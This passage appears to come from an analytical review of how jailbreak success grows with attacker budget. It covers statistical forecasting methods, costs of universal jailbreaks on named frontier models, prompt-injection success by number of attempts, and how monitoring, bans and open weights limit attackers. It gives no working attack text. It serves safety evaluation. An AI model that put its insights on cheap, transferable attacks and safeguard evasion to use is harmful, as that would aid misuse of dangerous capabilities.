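The formula also works backwards. The budget needed to reach a success rate of τ is

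N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

In the example, reaching 95% would take about 100,000 attempts per goal. This estimate is much more sensitive to errors in α, because α is now in the denominator of an exponent. An α of 0.35 gives about 38,000 attempts, and an α of 0.25 gives about 410,000. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues report, the forecasts were close to the true values: 466 attempts against 484, 382 against 320, and 197 against 223. But the forecasts used data from 200 attempts per goal, and the true values were at most about 2.4 times that number.

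### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues forecast ASR@1000 for twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, using a random sample of 100 of their 10,000 attempts per goal for each combination. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results average 1.66.) A baseline that substitutes each goal's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N had a mean absolute error of 12.04 points. The table shows four of the combinations, all with the HarmBench classifier as judge.

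| Attack and target | Measured ASR@1000 | SABER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix program, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random text changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Trained jailbreak writer, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The baseline is easy to beat because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. If each attempt at a goal has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 will succeed. Three of the twelve combinations had a true ASR@1000 above 99%, which leaves little room for prediction error. Without those three, the average errors are 2.1 percentage points for SABER and 15.6 for the baseline.

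Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. The worst forecast was 82.5%, against a true rate of 88.6%. Underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates, and a rising exponent would produce them. Errors measured in percentage points also look small when success is near 100%. In the last row of the table, SABER predicts that attacks will fail on 3.6% of the goals, nearly three times the true figure.

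Even ten attempts per goal were sometimes enough. From that many, SABER predicted 93.05% success at 50 attempts for the trained jailbreak writer against GPT-4.1-mini, and the actual rate was 93.3%. Using 40 goals instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. With about 8,000 attempts in total, making 200 at each of 40 goals worked about as well as making 50 at each of 159. In simulations with an unlimited supply of goals, ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals gave the steadiest estimate of α.

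All these forecasts stop at 1,000 attempts. The small test and the true result also came from the same pool of responses, so the target, the goals and the judge were identical. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one attack on one target with one list of goals, and that the forecast may fail if any of these changes.

### Rankings that change with the budget

A small test can mislead about which attack is stronger, as well as about how often an attack succeeds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves put the suffix program ahead of random text changes at five attempts, by about 43% to 38%, but it falls behind at about fifteen. SABER could in principle predict this reversal from the two exponents. But Feng and colleagues' tabulated forecasts for this pair start from 50 or 100 attempts, after the curves have crossed, so they don't show whether a five-attempt test would have been enough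 to predict it.

The safety ranking of target models can also change as the query budget grows. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When the models always chose the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, Llama at first looked safer than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 responses per request. By 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, so some of the late successes may be judging errors. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks one success out of many responses.

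### When one curve doesn't fit

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues tried a Beta forecast on an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. The targets used a defence called SAGE, which tells the model to assess each request before answering it. After 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, the attack had broken 67 goals on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. Because so many goals remained unbroken, the researchers used the version of the formula that allows for unbreakable goals.

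| Target | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted curve at 100 | Forecast for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The forecast for 1,000 attempts is impossible because it is lower than the success rate the attack had already reached with 100. Zhang and colleagues explain that the success rates had two peaks, with the attack working on nearly every attempt for some goals and only rarely for many others, and that a single Beta curve can't fit both peaks. They drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

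This was not quite a test of SABER, which chooses its parameters by maximising the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues instead matched the mean and variance of the success rates, which depend mostly on the easy goals. SABER would also have started from the measured 67%, so it could not have forecast a lower rate. But its slope could still have been wrong, because it would have come from one curve fitted to two groups of goals. A poor fit doesn't always produce a poor forecast, though. The two combinations that clearly failed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks had forecast errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the worst forecast came from a fit they had classed as marginal.

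The starting point for a forecast can also be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with another seed on different hardware, the attack succeeded on 8 goals instead of 15. Only about 0.2% of attempts succeeded on that model, so the count depended heavily on how some 20 successes happened to be spread across the goals. Evaluators most need forecasts for the strongest defences, but so few attempts succeed against these that forecasts for them are the least reliable.

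### Forecasting to 10,000 attempts

Biroli's alternative model replaces the Beta distribution with a roughly log-normal one, so the exponent keeps rising. He fitted it to 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of goals that attacks would still not have achieved at budgets up to 10,000. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's prediction was off, with 1 being a perfect prediction.

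| Target and judge | Biroli's model | Beta fit | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

These are the longest forecasts anyone has checked for this kind of attack, and Biroli's model did best in every row. But he drew 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per goal, three times as many as the 10,000-attempt run he was predicting. The comparison is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a tester with 100 responses per goal could find that shape.

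Biroli keeps goals with no successes in the fit as censored observations. Each contributes the probability of seeing no successes, which makes a high p unlikely without fixing p at zero. SABER's likelihood does the same when k = 0. Dropping such goals makes a model look more vulnerable than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, an analysis that left out the 20 goals with too few successes to fit individually estimated a typical success rate of about 13% per attempt, compared with 6% when Biroli included them. On Qwen2.5-7B with the HarmBench judge, leaving out the hard goals raised the forecast error from a factor of 1.07 to 1.5.

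He also fitted the model on half of the 400 goals and predicted the other half. With the HarmBench judge, the predictions were off by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for the Beta fit. With the Granite judge on the 3B model, they were off by a factor of nearly 3, compared with nearly 4 for the Beta fit. In that case, the result at large budgets depends on one or two goals, and even the right curve for the population of goals can't predict how hard the hardest goal on a particular list will be.

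### Forecasting the most dangerous query

The forecasts so far extrapolate to more attempts at each goal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates to more queries, using a test of 1,000 different queries to predict how effective the best of 100,000 from the same source will be.

Each query has some probability p of producing the forbidden behaviour. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

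ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly a straight line in ψ once ψ is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the best 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the best 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between those two points, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line is straight, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The best of 10,000 queries should succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%.

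Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested four Anthropic models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler model fitted to all the scores.

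Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of harmful answers in general, to save computation. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two attacker models, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts picked the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the actual difference between the two options was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts therefore give some warning of a change in rank, but they are not dependable.

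Angell and colleagues later replaced the single-sentence measure with estimates of how often a model gives any harmful answer. They adjust the model's internal activations to make it more compliant, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those responses, the estimated probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

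With these estimates for 7,725 queries, they used a random 30% to predict the worst query among the rest, and the predictions matched well. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. The remaining queries were only about twice as numerous as the sample, and the full set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of most requests in both groups. The result is stronger evidence for the better measurement of p than for extrapolating over several factors of ten.

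### Attackers who learn and defenders who respond

All of these methods work only if the chance of success stays constant from one attempt to the next. SABER does not use the order of successes and failures, which in an adaptive attack shows whether the attacker is learning. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt on each goal for the first 100 attempts, then discovers a weakness that raises it to 2%. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts per goal would see about 10% of the goals achieved and, assuming a constant chance, would forecast 26% at 300. The true figure would be 98%. The forecast can also be too high. If an attacker has a 1% chance per attempt for 100 attempts and then keeps trying an approach that never works, the forecast for 300 attempts is 95%, but success stays at 63%.

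Simple rewording can be enough for this to happen. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised that chance from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who noticed which wording came closest to succeeding and built on it would soon be making attempts that the tester's fitted distribution no longer described.

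Changing an attack's settings has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports that, for PAIR and one other family of attacks, the best single configuration failed on some goals where other configurations succeeded. If the success rate of one configuration levels off at 70%, an attacker could therefore still exceed that rate by switching to another, and a developer who patches only the tested configuration may remain exposed.

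Defenders can also change the odds by banning attackers or retraining the model. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, whereas a forecast without bans gives 63% at 1,000 attempts. Retraining the model partway through the attack would make earlier attempts a poor guide to later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest continually updating forecasts from live traffic, which would help a provider notice such changes but not predict them.

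### What an adaptive forecast would need

Existing methods can forecast the success of an attacker who keeps restarting if each complete run is treated as one trial. For example, a tester can run an adaptive attack ten times on each goal, with 100 attempts per run and no memory between runs, then use SABER to forecast the result of 100 such runs (10,000 attempts in total). The forecast doesn't apply to one continuous run of 10,000 attempts.

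For a continuous run, a tester might be able to use the query ratio to forecast the adaptive attack's success. Suppose the control breaks 60% of the goals in 100 attempts with α = 0.3, as in the earlier example, and the ratio at 1,000 attempts is 5. The forecast for the adaptive attack at 1,000 attempts is then the same as the control's forecast at 5,000, which is 88%, compared with 80% for the control at 1,000. The tester would need one forecast for the control, which SABER or Biroli's model could supply, and another for how the ratio changes as the run gets longer.

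The second forecast is still missing. In OpenAI's comparison, the sequential attacker's lead grew with the number of calls, but most of Nasr and colleagues' searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A tester who saw only the first hundred attempts couldn't tell which pattern would follow. The ratio also becomes infinite if revising breaks goals that the control can never break.

To find out whether the ratio is predictable, researchers would need several long, independent runs on each goal, with the result of every attempt recorded in order. They could fit a model to the first 100 attempts of each run, publish its forecast for the next 900, and compare the forecast with the actual results. To apply the forecast to a deployed system, they would also have to measure how quickly the provider detects and bans attackers. They would have to repeat the test whenever the system's safeguards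 change or a much stronger attacker model becomes available.

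## What budgets do tests of deployed systems use, and what do they find?

People who test deployed systems count the attacker's budget in dollars, attempts or hours of expert time. On each measure, some recent systems take far more effort to break than others.

### The dollar price of a universal jailbreak

The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports how much money it takes to break each model's safeguards. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four companies. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

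A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a collection of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. All 1,500 were fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack against the live target because running such a search for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of each random one | Estimated cost of finding the first, by subject |
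|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is the basis for the headline that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be small variations on the same idea. The last column therefore comes from a more careful estimate:

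cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per success × redundancy factor.

The estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on another 95, for a total of 103. The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost when successful candidates resemble one another. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first test, and one in fifty is a universal jailbreak. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, or 875 per universal jailbreak, which costs about $44. A redundancy factor of 1.5 would raise this to $66.

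If the attacker skips the screen and tests every candidate in full, the estimated costs are 5 to 11 times as high, reaching $6,200 for cyberattack requests on Gemini.

The technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that works on Grok in at least one subject, and no jailbreak worked reliably in biology. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every subject. It also prices cyberattacks on Grok at $24, but the more careful estimate is $206.

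### What it means that two models held

The $14,200 figure is a statistical bound of the kind used after zero successes, not the point at which FAR.AI stopped spending, since it set no spending limit. FAR.AI calculated the cost as if the expected number of successes had been three, the 95% upper limit. For 1,000 candidates, that would mean one universal jailbreak in every 333.

The bound applies to the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for under $1,500. The bound is the same for all four models in biology, although the models and their safeguards differ, because it reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. It therefore can't show which of the models that withstood the attacks is stronger.

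More importantly, the bound covers only random combinations of these 67 techniques. FAR.AI says that attacks that revise themselves can work well against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An adaptive attack could therefore cost less than $14,200 even when the reported result is "over $14,200".

The biology result is harder to interpret because the automated evaluation missed a third of the real successes in that subject. If it missed them at the same rate for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The rate must vary between attacks, since FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, some strong attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini may have been scored just below the threshold.

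FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting doesn't explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did too.

### Systems that fall without any adaptation

FAR.AI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a single fixed attack, it complied with up to 99.4%, and the attack worked in every subject they tested.

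A tester who sent only direct requests would have concluded that the model was well protected. If every request had a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt, it would take about 1,700 attempts per request to match the fixed attack's 99.4% success rate. Because the fixed attack already succeeds that often, adapting it could add at most 0.6 percentage points.

An attacker may not need a new fixed attack. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous version of the model worked without changes. For systems like these, a larger budget barely raises the success rate because it is already close to its maximum at small budgets.

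### Success by number of attempts

Some developers publish attack success rates at more than one budget in their system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives prompt injection results broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, has more recent figures for models from several developers. The tracker's misuse benchmarks give the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt, which may be a single message or a conversation.

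| Target | Attacker | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code, no added safeguards | Prompt injection | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | Prompt injection | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | Prompt injection | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | Prompt injection | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons | 1 | 2.9% |
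| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons | 1 | 6.2% |
| 26 models in a November 2026 contest | 4,508 people | 5.7 million messages | 2.8% of messages |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on its task. It resisted 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. This rise was slow, since eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79% if every scenario had been equally difficult.

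The two rates at 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that the test used 14 scenarios or a small multiple of that. With 14, the two rates would differ by three scenarios. Even if the outcomes differed in only those three, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25, which is weak evidence that the added safeguards help at this budget.

A single-attempt success rate, like those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, is a weak predictor of how often a persistent attacker will succeed, because that also depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty.

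Gray Swan's contest ran for twelve days and had a far larger budget than most tests, at more than 1,200 messages per participant. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke any model. Attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, succeeded 0.3% of the time, which would still be more than 600 breaks if it received an equal share of the messages. Because participants choose their targets and learn as they go, we can't use the average rate to predict what a newcomer or an expert would achieve with a given number of messages.

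In later system cards, Anthropic lists tests by outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers and participants in a live bug bounty, who earn money for finding weaknesses. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Readers have to check which configuration a result describes. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, and only the version for general use blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

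### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes to jailbreak because the tester could use a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much work.

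This is a large improvement, but it comes from comparing two systems on the subject that developers defend most heavily. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) says that finding one took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

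The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between capability and resistance, but they gave automated attackers 25 attempts, while the competition used attacks written by people.

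These hours come from tests that predate the current generation of models, so they don't show how long the same experts would need against a system released in late 2026. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, while larger tests use more and more compute. A real attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

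### What limits an attacker's budget

The leaderboard's dollar figures count only what the provider charges for tokens. FAR.AI's random search found one universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 for every 16 candidates, and it tested each one on 40 requests in the first stage. An attacker who copied this procedure would send about 640 requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks before the first success, and more to confirm it. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would send about 2,200.

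Those requests are cheap but easy to notice. If a provider allowed 100 a day, the search on Grok would take nearly a week from one account. If it closed an account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker would need 32 accounts, which could easily cost more than $58. Identity checks raise the cost of accounts further. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak avoids most of this cost, because a single request may be enough.

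Monitoring can also detect an attack after it has succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and reviewed recent usage. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model, that the rest contained only general public information, and that it had found no evidence of a dangerous breach. Outsiders can't repeat such a review because they don't have the usage records.

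Once a provider knows about a jailbreak, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and the attacker then has to repeat the development work. The provider decides how soon this happens. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

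### What removes the limits

Most of these limits disappear when the developer publishes the model's weights. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Someone who runs an open model on private hardware has no account to lose and leaves no record with the provider. The UK AI Security Institute adds that such a user can cheaply undo the model's refusal training, switch off any separate filters and ignore later patches. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to break.

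Testers therefore have to decide which protections to include. For its December 2026 safety index, the testing company Artificial Analysis used developers' own services for closed models but ran open models locally without safety classifiers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index compares the protections a determined user of each model would face, but it doesn't measure how well an open model would resist attack if a company hosted it behind good filters.

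An attacker targeting a closed model can still practise on a substitute pipeline, as McKenzie and colleagues did. An earlier version of the same model can also serve as a practice target, since an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Attackers can also switch models. If any of the four models on the leaderboard would meet an attacker's needs, the relevant price is Grok's $58, however strong the others are. An attacker who needs the most capable model may be able to wait for a comparable open one. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that open models lagged the best closed ones by four to eight months. A safeguard that holds for that long allows time for other defences, even if it can't keep the capability from attackers permanently.

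### Why hours, dollars and attempts don't convert

At an assumed $100 an hour for the expert's time, the seven-hour jailbreak would cost $700, far less than the $14,200 bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference doesn't show that the system in the seven-hour test was weaker, because the two attacks used different methods. The expert learned from each failure, while the $14,200 bound is for a program that combines known techniques at random and learns nothing.

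The leaderboard shows how much expertise can replace money. On Grok 4.5, 6% of random attacks and 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, so random selection would need about 12 times as many candidates to find one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%, a factor of about 26. The factor more than doubled between the two targets even though the expert and the techniques were the same. It can't be calculated for the two models that withstood the attacks.

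The number of hours an attacker spends doesn't determine the number of attempts either. In seven hours, a person who sends a message every two minutes makes 210 attempts, one who spends most of the time thinking might make only 20, and one who runs a program might make 20,000. These three attackers would look very different to a monitoring system. The dollar cost of their attempts would differ just as widely, and would change whenever the provider changed its prices.

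The tests also define success differently. FAR.AI requires an attack to work on three-quarters of the requests in a subject, while Gray Swan counts individual breaks. A single break is much easier to achieve than a method that works on most requests, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

Developers may be moving towards rating jailbreaks on separate scales. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a system modelled on the one that security engineers use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An attack that anyone can paste into a chat window would then score as easy to deploy, even if an expert took weeks to find it.
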